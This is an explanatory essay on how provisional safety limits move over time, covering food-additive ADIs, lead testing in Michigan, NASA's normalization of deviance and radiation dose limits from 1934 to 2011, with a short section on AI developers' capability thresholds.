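# Do provisional safety limits tighten or erode over time?

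## What is a provisional safety limit, and how can it move?

A safety limit caps people's exposure to something harmful. It might set the radiation dose a hospital worker may receive in a year, or the amount of a food colouring a child can eat every day. A limit is provisional when a regulator adopts it knowing that the evidence is incomplete and expecting to revise it. Regulators have set provisional limits since at least the 1930s, because people are usually exposed to a hazard long before studies of it are finished, and waiting would leave them with no limit in the meantime. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have published something similar. They promise stronger precautions for models that reach specified levels of ability, without yet knowing how dangerous those models would be.

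The promised revision can have several outcomes. New evidence may show that the hazard is worse or milder than the regulator feared. An industry may find the limit expensive and press the regulator to loosen it, or the review date may pass without action. Telling these outcomes apart requires some knowledge of how regulators set limits.

### From a study to a number

For most chemicals the starting point is an animal experiment. Toxicologists give groups of rats different doses for months or years, compare each group with an undosed one, and look for the highest dose at which they can detect no harm. This is the no-effect level (NOAEL, for no-observed-adverse-effect level, in the technical literature). They then divide it by an uncertainty factor, a number that allows for what the experiment cannot show:

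limit = no-effect level ÷ uncertainty factor

The usual factor is 100. WHO's *Assessing human health risks of chemicals* (1994) explains it as two factors of ten multiplied together, one in case humans are more sensitive than the test animals and one because some humans are more sensitive than others. The figure began as a judgement by Lehman and Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration, who proposed it in 1954. Three years later JECFA, the expert committee that assesses food additives for the United Nations' food and health agencies, accepted it as an adequate margin. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* calls the number arbitrary. Later reviews of how people differ in breaking down and reacting to chemicals, however, found ten a reasonable default for human variation, according to WHO/FAO's *Principles and methods for the risk assessment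 of chemicals in food* (2020).

Suppose the no-effect level of an additive is 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. The regulator divides this by 100 to get the acceptable daily intake (ADI), the amount judged safe to eat every day for life. The ADI is therefore 0.05 mg/kg, so a person weighing 60 kg could eat 3 mg a day. If nobody has yet tested the additive's effect on reproduction, the regulator may divide by 200 instead of 100, which lowers the limit to 0.025 mg/kg, or 1.5 mg a day for the same person. This lower limit is a temporary ADI, due for review when the missing study arrives.

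In June 2026, for example, JECFA set a temporary ADI of 3.8 mg/kg for the sweetener neohesperidin dihydrochalcone, to apply until someone submits a fuller reproductive study. It reached this figure by dividing the no-effect level from a 90-day rat study, 760 mg/kg, by 200 (JECFA, *Summary and Conclusions*, 2026).

Both numbers in the division are less certain than they look. The no-effect level has to be one of the doses tested, so it may be well below the true threshold if those doses were widely spaced. It can also be above the threshold. WHO/FAO warn that when groups of animals are small, 10% or more may suffer harm that statistical tests don't detect. Larger and better studies tend to find harm at lower doses, so repeating an experiment with more animals can lower a limit.

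The default European factor for animal data is still 100, according to *Guidance on the scientific data requirements for an application for authorisation* (Castle, Andreassen and colleagues, 2026), but practice varies a lot. WHO reported factors from 1 to 10,000. Of 46 Japanese assessments in *Scientific Basis of Tolerable Daily Intake Derivation in Japan*, 21 used a factor of 1,000 and only eight used 100.

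### When no dose counts as safe

Dividing a no-effect level by 100 makes sense only if the harm has a threshold, a dose below which it does not occur. Toxicologists do not usually assume a threshold for chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA. Any dose may carry some risk, so there is no true no-effect level to divide, and JECFA has not set intake limits for substances known to act this way. Radiation protection uses a similar assumption, the linear no-threshold model, in which cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, starting from zero.

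If risk is proportional to dose and 10 mg/kg gives tumours to one animal in ten, then 0.0001 mg/kg should give them to one in a million. A regulator that accepts a risk of one in a million sets the limit at that dose, while one that accepts one in a hundred thousand sets it ten times higher on the same evidence. WHO declined to derive limits for such substances because doing so takes "socio-political judgements of acceptable health risk".

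JECFA also distrusts the extrapolation itself because readers may mistake the result for the actual risk. It prefers to report a margin of exposure, the ratio of a dose that causes a small, measured effect in animals to the dose people get. Another approach is to cut exposure as far as practicable and keep cutting it as technology improves. In radiation protection this is called ALARA, the rule that doses should be as low as reasonably achievable, even when they are already below the limit.

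For these hazards, then, a limit can change without new evidence about the hazard. A cheaper filter or a public less willing to accept the risk may be reason enough to change it.

### The official forms

Provisional limits go by different names in different fields. The main ones are:

- Tolerance dose: the early name in radiation protection for an amount of radiation that experts believed a worker could bear without injury.
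- Temporary ADI: an ADI with an extra uncertainty factor, in force until requested studies arrive.
- Provisional tolerable weekly intake (PTWI): the weekly intake of a food contaminant that JECFA judges tolerable on present evidence, used for contaminants that build up in the body.
- Interim or provisional listing: legal permission to go on using a substance while its safety testing continues.

Only some of these limits have a deadline. A temporary ADI comes with a timetable, and JECFA can extend it or withdraw it if the studies don't arrive. A PTWI has no set end date. WHO/FAO explain that it is called "provisional" because there are few reliable data on what happens to people at exposures near those of concern. Agencies also disagree about when a temporary limit is appropriate. Castle and colleagues write that the European panel may set one while re-evaluating an additive already in use,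 but will not do so to let a new additive onto the market with gaps in its data.

A limit can become provisional without changing its number. In June 2026, JECFA considered tests suggesting that one of the sorbitan esters, a family of emulsifiers, might damage chromosomes. It replaced the group's full ADI of 0–25 mg/kg with a temporary ADI of 0–25 mg/kg. The permitted intake stayed the same even though WHO/FAO say JECFA always applies a larger uncertainty factor when it sets a temporary ADI.

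### Four ways to move

The number is the easiest part of a limit to follow, but the sorbitan case shows how little we can learn from it. A limit also has a scope, a duty attached to it, and a method for checking whether anyone has exceeded it. Any of these four parts can change while the others stay the same.

Regulators can move a limit by changing its number. In January 2025, Michigan lowered its action level for lead in drinking water from 15 parts per billion to 12, according to *More drinking water protections now in place* (2025) from EGLE, the state's environment department.

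A limit's scope is the set of people, substances or activities it covers. European ADIs for additives, for example, do not apply to infants under 16 weeks, whom regulators assess separately. Changing that age would change whom the ADIs protect without changing their values.

The duty is what somebody must do because of the limit. An ADI alone doesn't require anyone to do anything. JECFA calculated in June 2026 that children could take in nearly four times the temporary ADI for monk fruit extract, another sweetener, if manufacturers used it as proposed, but food law determines whether manufacturers may use it that way. In other cases, the rule itself includes the duty. A rule that requires a water company to dig up its lead pipes when lead reaches 12 parts per billion is much stricter than one that requires it to write to its customers at the same level. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study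 of how AI companies change their safety documents, uses the finer categories of scope, threshold, actor, strength of obligation, disclosure and consequence. The last four all concern duty, covering who owes it, how binding it is, what they must publish, and what follows from a bad result.

Method of measurement is the least visible of the four, and it produces the hardest cases.

### Tightening, loosening, erosion and freezing

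Tightening a provisional limit means revising it to permit less exposure or demand more protection. Loosening is the reverse, whether or not the evidence justifies it. Erosion is loosening that new evidence about the hazard does not explain. Freezing means that a provisional limit stays in force unchanged long after its planned review, or after the evidence has changed. The following example applies these terms to the additive with a temporary ADI of 0.025 mg/kg.

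| What happens | Term |
|---|---|
| The new study finds harm at 5 mg/kg and none at 1, and the ADI becomes 0.01 | Tightening |
| The new study finds no harm at 5 mg/kg, and the ADI becomes 0.05 | Loosening, but not erosion |
| No study arrives, and the ADI becomes 0.05 because manufacturers ask for it | Loosening, and erosion |
| No study arrives, and 0.025 is still in force twenty years later | Freezing |
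| The regulator reviews new data on time and keeps 0.025 | None of these |

The last row matters because an unchanged limit is weak evidence of neglect. When JECFA reviewed phosphates in 2026, it recalculated the limit as 76 mg/kg, which was close enough to the existing 70 mg/kg that it kept the old figure.

Erosion is the hardest of the four to establish because it depends on why a regulator acted, and regulators often have several reasons at once. A change can also be erosion without being wrong, since a society may knowingly accept more risk in return for something it wants. Some revisions tighten a limit in one respect and loosen it in another, for example by adding a new duty while raising the permitted number. Zhu counts a commitment that moves in both directions as weakened and flags it as mixed. This rule is workable, but it biases the tally towards weakening.

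Lead in Michigan's tap water is a good test of these terms. Much of the lead comes from the pipes, so a result depends on which water the tester collects. The first litre has been standing in or near the tap, while the fifth comes from further upstream, where a lead pipe may connect the house to the main. After the Flint water crisis, Michigan kept its action level at 15 parts per billion but began requiring a fifth-litre sample as well as a first-litre one in homes with lead pipes. The head of the environment department warned that results would probably rise because the testing had changed, not because the water had changed (State of Michigan, *Gov. Whitmer announces public awareness campaign on new Lead and Copper Rule*, 2019).

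By November 2019, 21 Michigan water systems had exceeded the federal lead level, nine of them because of the new sampling, according to state officials cited in Michigan Public's *State's stricter drinking water requirements turn up more lead* (2019). In *Lessons from the first year of compliance sampling*, Betanzo (2021) found that among systems with lead service lines, the share over 15 parts per billion rose from 2% under the old method to 13% under the new one.

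A change in testing is a tightening if the same water, from the same tap, passed before and fails now. Some of Michigan's water did, so adding the fifth litre was a tightening, even though the limit stayed at 15. Someone who looked only at the limit would miss the change, and someone who looked only at the results might wrongly think the water had got worse. If the state had started with both samples and later dropped the fifth litre, that would have been a loosening, also with the limit still at 15.

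Other changes of method can make a limit stricter in some cases and laxer in others. Betanzo notes that the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2021 revision of the federal rule replaced the first-litre sample with the fifth. That should be stricter where the lead comes from the service line, but may be laxer where it comes from the tap.

The later cut to 12 parts per billion was also a tightening, but the existing rule had already set its date, so no discovery about lead prompted it. EGLE's *Action level exceedance* explains that the action level measures how well a supplier controls corrosion and is not a health-based standard; the goal for lead is zero.

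### Capability thresholds in AI

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states how it will judge and handle severe risks from its most capable models. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, and nine of them used capability thresholds (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). A capability threshold is a level of model ability that, once reached, should trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), if a model can meaningfully help novices to create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer tightens security, controls access and monitors use. Most thresholds are stated in words, whereas a chemical limit is a number, and Bengio and colleagues observe that the frameworks typically lack the explicit quantitative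 risk thresholds used in aviation or nuclear power. The companies themselves describe their thresholds as provisional. Anthropic, in a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), presented its thresholds as its "current understanding" of the most pressing catastrophic risks, and listed other capabilities for which it could not yet say where the threshold should lie.

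A capability threshold is more like the lead action level than an ADI, because reaching it triggers duties and is not in itself a breach. A company can loosen this kind of limit in two ways. It can raise the threshold, for instance from helping someone with undergraduate science training build a weapon to helping a state weapons programme, so that models between those two levels no longer need the stronger safeguards. Or it can keep the threshold and weaken the duties, so that a model that would once have led to a halt now leads to a review. Both changes count as loosening, even if good evidence supports them, because a model with the same abilities is now subject to weaker protections. As with lead, measurement also matters, because a test that fails to draw out everything a model can do can place it below a threshold it has already passed.

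## Which way should a well-set limit be expected to move?

A regulator that adopts a provisional limit expects to revise it, but if it has used its evidence well, it should not be able to predict the direction. If it is fairly sure that next year's study will justify a lower limit, it already has a reason to lower the limit today. Once it has acted on everything it can foresee, only surprises are left to move the limit, and these should not favour one direction on average.

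Statisticians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale. For a probability p that someone revises over time, the formula is:

E[pₜ₊₁ | p₁, …, pₜ] = pₜ

Given all the estimates so far, the next one should on average equal the current one. In *Beliefs Across Time*, Denain and Steinhardt give the example of someone who forecasts Friday's weather twice a week, always giving an 80% chance of rain on Monday and 20% on Tuesday. Both forecasts are about the same Fridays, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. Someone who says 50% on Monday, then moves to 60% or 40% equally often after watching the television forecast, can be right on both days.

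Real forecasters fall short of this ideal. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) examined over three thousand people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events and found that their beliefs moved about 20% more than the reduction in their uncertainty justified.

### A limit with three possible answers

Suppose present evidence makes it equally likely that the highest safe intake of a chemical is 1, 4 or 16 milligrams a day. A later study will reveal the true level, and the regulator will then move the limit there. Regulators multiply and divide by safety factors, so it makes sense to measure movement in ratios (a logarithmic scale) and count each fourfold change as one step.

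| Starting limit | True level is 1 | True level is 4 | True level is 16 | Average movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Down one step | No change | Up one step | Zero |
| 1 | No change | Up one step | Up two steps | Up one step |
| 16 | Down two steps | Down one step | No change | Down one step |

A limit of 4 has no expected trend. A regulator that starts at 1 out of caution can later loosen the limit or leave it alone, but will never need to tighten it. One that starts at 16 because factories can meet that limit without new equipment can only tighten it or leave it alone. The study is the same in every row. A steady trend across many limits therefore reflects both how regulators chose their starting points and what they learned afterwards.

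A limit can rise more often than it falls and still have zero average movement. Suppose the study can only show whether the true level is 1. There is a one-in-three chance that it is, in which case the limit falls from 4 to 1. Otherwise the limit rises to 8, which is midway between 4 and 16 in ratio terms. Rises are twice as common as falls but half as large on that scale, so the average is zero. Someone who counts tightenings and loosenings without recording their size could mistake this for a trend.

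The expected change also depends on the scale. In plain milligrams, the three levels average 7, so a limit of 4 would rise by 3 milligrams on average.

### Reasons to start strict

A regulator may have good reason to start below its best estimate. A limit set too high may make people ill, while one set too low deprives manufacturers of sales and consumers of a product. Suppose the harm from a mistake is proportional to the number of steps by which the limit is off. If each step too high does more than twice as much harm as each step too low, the best starting limit is 1, even though the middle estimate is still 4. Ng (2018) similarly suggests that weather forecasters overstate the chance of rain because a ruined picnic annoys people more than an unexpectedly fine day pleases them.

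In *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, Christoffersen and Diebold (1997) worked out how large a deliberate bias of this kind should be. For one standard way of weighting overestimates and underestimates unequally, and with normally distributed errors, the bias should be proportional to the variance, a measure of the remaining uncertainty. Applied to a safety limit, this means that the margin should shrink and the limit should rise as studies reduce the uncertainty. But Diebold (2014) later pointed out that under some other unequal weightings, the plain average is still the best forecast.

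Temporary ADIs should behave in much the same way. If the missing study shows no new harm and the regulator drops an extra factor of two, the limit doubles. If four in five such studies have this result, the fifth would have to cut the limit to a sixteenth of its temporary value for the average movement to be zero. Temporary ADIs should therefore loosen on average unless bad results are common or severe.

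In *Retrospective cumulative dietary risk assessment of craniofacial alterations by residues of pesticides*, European experts judged that resolving the toxicological uncertainties about one group of pesticides would probably widen the safety margin for highly exposed people in Germany. Their median estimate was a factor of 1.31. They thought the method of choosing no-effect levels and the design of the key studies had both made the pesticides look more dangerous than they were.

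Irreversible harm is another reason to start with a strict limit. Once a persistent chemical has spread through the soil, tightening the limit is too late to prevent the contamination, whereas a limit that proves too strict can be loosened. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) developed the economic form of this argument. They argued that a society that expects to learn more should favour decisions it can reverse, even if it is indifferent to risk. The value of waiting for information before taking an irreversible step is called quasi-option value, and the OECD notes that it depends on a real opportunity to learn.

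*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) found that the prospect of learning more about a risk does not always justify early caution. In the paper's model, people consume something that may be toxic, part of their early exposure stays with them, and scientists later learn more about the damage. The prospect of learning has two opposite effects on early consumption. People worry less about the future because they can adjust their behaviour later, so they consume more now. But they may also learn that the damage is severe, and a prudent society consumes less now because of that possibility.

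In the cases Gollier and colleagues could settle, holding back is best only if prudence (the tendency to save more when the future looks riskier) is more than twice as strong as risk aversion. In a numerical example that meets this condition, better information cut the best level of early consumption from 10 to 4, and to below 2 when nobody could undo past exposure. In another example, with people more averse to risk, better information could raise early consumption.

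Spending on safety can also be irreversible. A factory cannot recover the full cost of its filters if the chemical proves harmless. Gollier and colleagues cite a model by Kolstad in which such spending makes early precaution a mistake. A regulator that worried mainly about wasted equipment would start with a lax limit and tighten it as the evidence grew stronger.

### Who pays for the evidence, and who pays for the limit

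The toy example assumes that someone will do the study whatever its likely result. In practice, the people with the most to gain from a particular answer often supply the evidence. *Establishment of cumulative assessment groups of pesticides* reports that the first-hand information on European pesticides is in studies companies submit when they apply for approval.

Suppose the limit is 4, the true safe level is equally likely to be 1, 4 or 16, and a manufacturer that knows the true level submits a study only if it is 16. One limit in three then rises to 16, and the rest stay at 4, including those for chemicals whose true safe level is 1. No limit is ever lowered, although nobody has falsified anything. A regulator that understood the manufacturer's incentives would infer from a missing study that the true level is 1 or 4, and would lower the limit to 2, which is midway between them in ratio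 terms. The average movement would then be zero again. JECFA sometimes withdraws a temporary ADI when studies do not arrive, which is a blunt version of this response.

Selective evidence can also push limits down. A rival producer might pay for studies in the hope of finding harm, and Gollier and Treich (2020) warn in *Precautionary principle* that precaution can be a cover for protectionism. Larger and better experiments may also lower limits, even when nobody running them hopes to find harm. A regulator that knows this should allow for it in the first limit. If it doesn't, its limits will tend to tighten as studies improve.

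Compliance costs can push a limit in either direction. If a regulator chose 16 because industry could meet it, cheaper filters make a lower limit practical. If it chose 1 and meeting that limit is expensive, firms have a reason to ask for 4 even if no one has learned anything new. Gollier and Treich (2003) argue that precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy. Firms save most from a looser limit before they buy the equipment to meet the stricter one, so pressure to loosen is probably strongest around adoption and weaker after they have bought it.

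### Drift in practice

Organisations can also weaken a safety standard gradually, without deciding to revise it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept as normal what their own standards once treated as a fault. She developed the idea by studying NASA's decisions before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, when hot gas escaped past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets.

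Engineers had seen damage to O-rings on earlier flights. Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that a flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, which persuaded them that they had fixed the problem. Later, damage became so frequent that it seemed to show the machine was working as predicted. Deadlines and the need for annual funding discouraged a long investigation, and senior reviewers relied on the project engineers' own analysis.

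The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, traced a similar decline in the rules for the shuttle's main engines. NASA seems to have begun with a rule that two sample engines must each run without failure for twice the time it wanted to certify. It later applied the rule to components instead of whole engines. Some turbine blades then developed cracks, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA set the blades' limit at 1,375 seconds, which removed the twofold margin. Finally, officials argued that only a complete fracture should count as a failure, which meant that no engine had ever failed. US aviation regulators counted a crack as a failure. Feynman conceded that inspecting the blades between flights might make the looser definition safe, but doubted that anyone knew enough about how fast cracks grew.

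Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, proposed that practice moves towards the boundary of what is safe as managers look for lower costs and workers for less effort. Where several safeguards overlap, breaching one has no visible effect, so safeguards can decay without anyone noticing. Rasmussen also warned that excessive margins are "likely to deteriorate in unpredictable ways under pressure". People can exceed a cautious limit of 1 many times before they see any harm, so it may be harder to maintain than it looks.

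This theory predicts that the written number will often stay the same while the method of measurement or the duty attached to the number weakens. It also predicts that reforms after an accident will fade. Vaughan reports that NASA undid some of its post-Challenger improvements, partly because of political and budgetary decisions in the White House and Congress, before it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, 17 years after the first.

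It is hard to estimate how common such drift is, because most of the evidence comes from accident investigations, which leave out organisations that kept to their standards and those that drifted without an accident. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduced the drift in a computer simulation, but this shows only that the mechanism is coherent.

### Limits are also choices

The martingale argument applies to beliefs about a hazard. A limit combines such a belief with a decision about how much protection to provide:

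limit = estimated safe level ÷ margin

If the estimate has no predictable trend on a ratio scale, then any predictable trend in the limit must come from the margin. Massachusetts's advisers on perchlorate, a drinking-water contaminant, started from the same dose but disagreed about the margin. The dose was 7 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per day, at which a study in healthy adults had found a minimal effect. According to *Basis of the Massachusetts Reference Dose and Drinking Water Standard for Perchlorate*, most of the advisers supported dividing it by 100, which gives a limit of 0.07. One preferred a factor of 300, which gives 0.02, and another a factor of 30, which gives 0.23. A different committee could therefore have moved the limit about tenfold without any new data.

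A regulator need not treat a foreseeable change in values like a foreseeable change in evidence. If it expects new evidence to show that a chemical is more harmful than previously thought, it should tighten the limit now. If it expects people to be richer in thirty years and less willing to accept risk, it need not impose their preferences on people today. A limit can therefore fall predictably for decades without anyone having reasoned badly. The ALARA principle, which calls for keeping exposure as low as reasonably achievable, makes such reductions a matter of policy.

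A long downward trend is therefore weak evidence that the first limit was set carelessly. Comparing each revision with the risk estimate of the time is more informative. If the limit fell while the estimate stayed the same, something other than new evidence about the hazard must explain the change.

### Telling the explanations apart

Several explanations predict the same direction of movement, so the histories of limits on radiation, chemicals and food additives can distinguish between them only if those histories also record what accompanied each change.

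| Explanation | Expected movement | What should accompany it |
|---|---|---|
| The first limit was the best estimate | No average trend | Surprises in both directions |
| Errors on the unsafe side cost more | Loosening | Better data and smaller uncertainty factors |
| Harm is irreversible | Usually loosening | A strict start for hazards that persist, then reassuring data |
| Safety spending is irreversible | Tightening | A lax start, then firmer evidence of harm |
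| Only firms that want a higher limit supply studies | Loosening or freezing | Favourable studies, or none |
| The first limit was what industry could meet | Tightening | Cheaper controls or better technology |
| Firms resist the cost of a strict limit | Loosening, often erosion | Objections about cost without new data on harm |
| Practice drifts | Erosion, often with the number unchanged | Waivers, weaker tests or redefined failures |
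| Values change | Either direction | A new limit with the same risk estimate |

The history of a single limit can rarely show whether it was well set. Augenblick and Rabin proved that when someone reports only the expected value of a quantity, and nobody knows how uncertain they were, any sequence of revisions could come from rational learning. A limit that fell five times in a row may reflect five findings that the hazard was worse than expected. Ten limits that fell together are not much better evidence if one discovery lowered them all.

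## Why did radiation dose limits fall from 1934 to 2011?

Between 1934 and 1990, the international limit on a radiation worker's whole-body dose fell from about 500 millisieverts a year to 20. No revision raised it, leaving aside the higher allowances for emergencies. Different cuts had different causes: radiation proved more dangerous than expected, the first limit was lax, and people became less willing to accept the risk.

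Two groups of experts made most of the decisions. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), founded in 1928, recommends limits that many governments then write into law. Its US counterpart, founded in 1929 and now called the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements (NCRP), advises American regulators.

Their early limits were in roentgens, which measure how much X-rays or gamma rays ionise the air. Later limits were in rems and then millisieverts (mSv), which measure the energy the body absorbs, adjusted for how harmful each kind of radiation is. For X-rays, one roentgen is roughly one rem, or 10 mSv. The annual figures below assume 250 to 300 working days or 50 working weeks. For comparison, the average American in the 1990s received about 3.6 mSv a year from natural and artificial sources.

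| Date | Limit | mSv a year | Stated reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 | Mutscheller: 1/100 of a skin-reddening dose a month | About 700 | Staff tolerated ten times as much | A few apparently healthy X-ray workers |
| 1934 | ICRP: 0.2 roentgen a day | 500–600 | The 1925 dose in the new unit | The same |
| 1934 | US: 0.1 roentgen a day | 250–300 | Uncertainty | The same |
| 1949–50 | 0.3 roentgen a week, measured in air | 150 | Old limit too close to the threshold for harm | Wartime research on animals and people |
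| 1957–58 | 5 rem for each year of age over 18 | 50 on average | Scientific opinion and expected growth in radiation use | Genetic studies, but no sign of injury at the old limit |
| 1977 | 50 mSv | 50 | Average risk similar to that in safe industries | First official estimate of cancer risk per unit of dose |
| 1990 | 20 mSv, averaged over five years | 20 | Cancer risk higher than estimated in 1977 | Longer follow-up of bomb survivors and revised doses |
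| 1990 | Public: 1 mSv | 1 | The same | The same |
| 2011 | Lens of the eye: 20 mSv, averaged over five years | 20 | Cataracts at lower doses than expected | Studies of bomb survivors and other exposed groups |

### Limits based on healthy workers

The first X-ray users had no instrument for measuring dose, so they judged it by its effects. Lambert writes in *Radiation* that William Rollins, a Boston dentist, considered an X-ray tube adequately shielded if a photographic plate outside it did not fog within seven minutes. Others used the dose that reddened the skin as their measure.

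In 1925 the American physicist Arthur Mutscheller turned this second measure into a limit. He estimated that doctors and technicians in shielded X-ray rooms were receiving about a tenth of a skin-reddening dose each month, found no injuries among them, and set the limit at a tenth of that dose for safety. Lambert converts this limit to roughly 700 mSv a year.

The ICRP's 1934 limit was about the same dose as the earlier limit, expressed in a new unit. In *The Evolution of Radiation Protection*, Meinhold derives it from a skin-reddening dose of about 600 roentgens, which divided by 100 and then by 30 days gives 0.2 roentgen a day. The annual dose appears to fall from 700 mSv to 500 or 600 mSv because the later figure counts only working days instead of every day of the year.

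The US limit of 0.1 roentgen a day dates from 1934 and seems to have been the first American figure, not a cut from an earlier one. It was in print on 17 March 1934, in a note in the Bureau of Standards' *Radium Protection for Amounts up to 300 Milligrams* (1934), along with a warning not to rely on it too heavily. The Institute of Medicine's *History of Radiation Regulation in Medicine* (1996) instead dates the limit to 1936 and describes it as a reduction from 0.2. That is the date of the committee's X-ray handbook, the National Bureau of Standards' *X-Ray Protection* (1936), which called the limit "provisional" and advised generous safety factors.

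Meinhold reports that Lauriston Taylor, who chaired the US committee, proposed the limit of 0.1 roentgen because of the uncertainty. It was only slightly stricter than the ICRP's limit of 0.2, because the two were measured differently. The ICRP measured dose at the surface of the body, where radiation scattered back from the tissues adds to the reading, while Americans measured it in the air. The ICRP later equated 0.5 roentgen at the surface with 0.3 in air. At that ratio, its limit of 0.2 was about 0.12 on the American scale.

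The evidence behind both numbers was a larger problem. The committees aimed to prevent the injuries they could see, but leukaemia can appear decades after exposure and solid tumours typically take 25 to 40 years. A technician's apparent good health in 1924 was therefore weak evidence of safety. Lambert notes that by 1934 more than 200 radiologists had reportedly died of cancers attributed to radiation. Many had probably received much higher doses than Mutscheller's technicians, but few had dose records.

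### The first real cut

At conferences between 1949 and 1952, American, British and Canadian scientists pooled their findings from wartime research. They recommended a limit of 0.3 roentgen a week for the blood-forming organs, about half what US workers had been allowed. In London in July 1950, the ICRP made a similar change, cutting its limit at the body's surface from 1 roentgen a week to 0.5.

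The limits fell mainly because of new evidence. The ICRP thought that its old limit was "very close to the probable threshold for adverse effects" (National Bureau of Standards, *Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection*, 1951). Workers were also encountering more penetrating radiation, which delivers more of its dose to the bone marrow. Because the evidence was poor and some of the damage was irreversible, the ICRP also began asking users to reduce exposure to the lowest possible level, even below the limit.

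By contrast, the 1941 limit for radium inside the body was still essentially in force in the 1990s. The committee that set it had 27 cases to work from, many of them people who had swallowed radium while painting luminous watch dials or taking patent medicines. Meinhold reports no effects in the seven who carried less than 0.5 micrograms, and injuries of varying severity in people with 1.2 to 23 micrograms. The committee chose 0.1 micrograms, an amount its members said they would accept in their own wives or daughters. One likely reason the limit lasted is that the committee had studied injured people as well as healthy ones, many years after exposure.

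### From a tolerated dose to an accepted risk

In 1954 the NCRP replaced the "tolerance dose" with a "maximum permissible dose", a dose not expected to cause appreciable injury during a person's lifetime. Unlike the old limit, the new limit allowed for some risk, which the committee judged small enough to accept.

In 1954, the Bravo hydrogen bomb test spread fallout over the Pacific and contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. Public alarm led to reviews by the US National Academy of Sciences, Britain's Medical Research Council and a new United Nations committee, UNSCEAR. The reviewers worried most about inherited damage. Experiments on fruit flies and mammals had shown that radiation causes mutations, and an early analysis of children born to atomic bomb survivors seemed to show an altered ratio of boys to girls.

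Inherited damage called for a different kind of limit. A weekly cap protects the blood, which can partly recover between exposures, but mutations accumulate until a person has children. The US reviewers therefore proposed at most 50 roentgens by the age of 30 and another 50 by 40. The ICRP and NCRP adopted a similar rule:

maximum total dose in rem = 5 × (age − 18)

Under this rule, a worker could receive 60 rem by age 30 and 110 rem by age 40, an average of 5 rem (50 mSv) a year. The short-term cap was 3 rem in any 13 weeks, so a worker with unused allowance could receive up to 12 rem (120 mSv) in a single year.

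The NCRP's *Maximum Permissible Radiation Exposures to Man*, dated April 1958, gives two reasons for the lower limits. The committee wanted to follow the trend of scientific opinion, and it expected radiation use to grow. It had no positive evidence that the earlier levels had injured anyone. Growth in use matters if the concern is harm to a whole population, because the same dose per worker causes more total harm when there are more workers. The committee gave existing installations up to five years from January 1957 to comply and considered the risk of the delay very small, if not negligible.

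The 1958 rules also limited exposure outside controlled areas to 5 mSv a year for any individual. For the whole population, the recommended average was 5 rem over 30 years, or about 1.7 mSv a year. NCRP said it set the lower limits because of the number of people exposed, not because of evidence of injury to individuals.

The genetic evidence later weakened, as further analysis showed that the finding about the sex ratio was wrong and researchers found no inherited effects in the survivors' children. On its own, this should have been a reason to loosen the limit. But by the early 1960s the survivors were developing leukaemia at elevated rates, followed later by other cancers, and the 50 mSv average stayed, now justified by the risk of cancer.

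### What the bomb survivors revealed

Most of what scientists know about radiation and cancer comes from the Life Span Study, which has followed about 120,000 people since 1950, most of them survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Researchers estimated each survivor's dose from their location and shielding, then compared death rates at different doses. The group is valuable because it includes both sexes, all ages and a wide range of doses. It is a weaker guide to workplace risks because the survivors received their dose almost at once, whereas workers receive theirs over decades.

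In 1977 the ICRP used this and other evidence to put a number on the risk for the first time. Roger Clarke, a former chair of the commission, describes the reasoning in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Evolution of ICRP Recommendations 1977, 1990 and 2007* (2011). The commission estimated the risk of fatal cancer at 1% per sievert. Where the 50 mSv limit applied, workers received only about 5 mSv a year on average. At that dose their annual risk was:

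0.005 sieverts × 1% per sievert = 1 in 20,000

The commission kept the figure at 50 mSv a year because it judged radiation work about as safe as industries with a good safety record, which had fewer than one fatal accident a year per 10,000 workers. That comparison applied to the average radiation worker, and someone who received the full 50 mSv faced a risk of 1 in 2,000, five times the benchmark. The revision still tightened the limit for a few people, because 50 mSv was now the most anyone was allowed to receive in a year, whereas the old formula had allowed up to 120.

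By 1990 the estimate had risen to 4% per sievert for workers and 5% for the whole population. Clarke attributes the rise mainly to a change in how scientists projected future cancers. The 1977 estimate assumed that radiation added cancers independently of a person's natural risk. As the survivors aged, their solid tumours instead fitted a pattern in which radiation raised the natural rate by a percentage. The two assumptions give very different projections because natural cancer rates climb steeply with age. A 10% increase adds one death a year per 100,000 people at an age when the natural rate is 10, but 100 deaths at an age when it is 1,000.

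The other reason was that physicists recalculated the mix of neutrons and gamma rays from the bombs and concluded that survivors had received less radiation than previously thought. The number of cancers was the same, so each unit of dose must have caused more of them. If 1,000 people receive 1 sievert each and ten die as a result, the risk is 1% per sievert. If their true dose was 0.8 sieverts, the risk is 1.25% per sievert.

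The ICRP responded by cutting the workers' limit to 20 mSv a year averaged over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any one year. The estimated risk to workers from a given dose had quadrupled, so the commission would have had to set the limit at 12.5 mSv to keep the risk from a year at the limit at the level it had estimated in 1977. Although the new limit was much stricter, the commission knowingly accepted an estimated risk of 1 in 1,250, higher than the 1 in 2,000 of the 1977 calculation.

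The public limit fell further, from 5 mSv a year to 1. In its 1977 recommendations, the commission had already reasoned that a lifetime average of 1 mSv a year was appropriate for the public, but it kept the limit at 5 because experience showed that this was enough to achieve that average.

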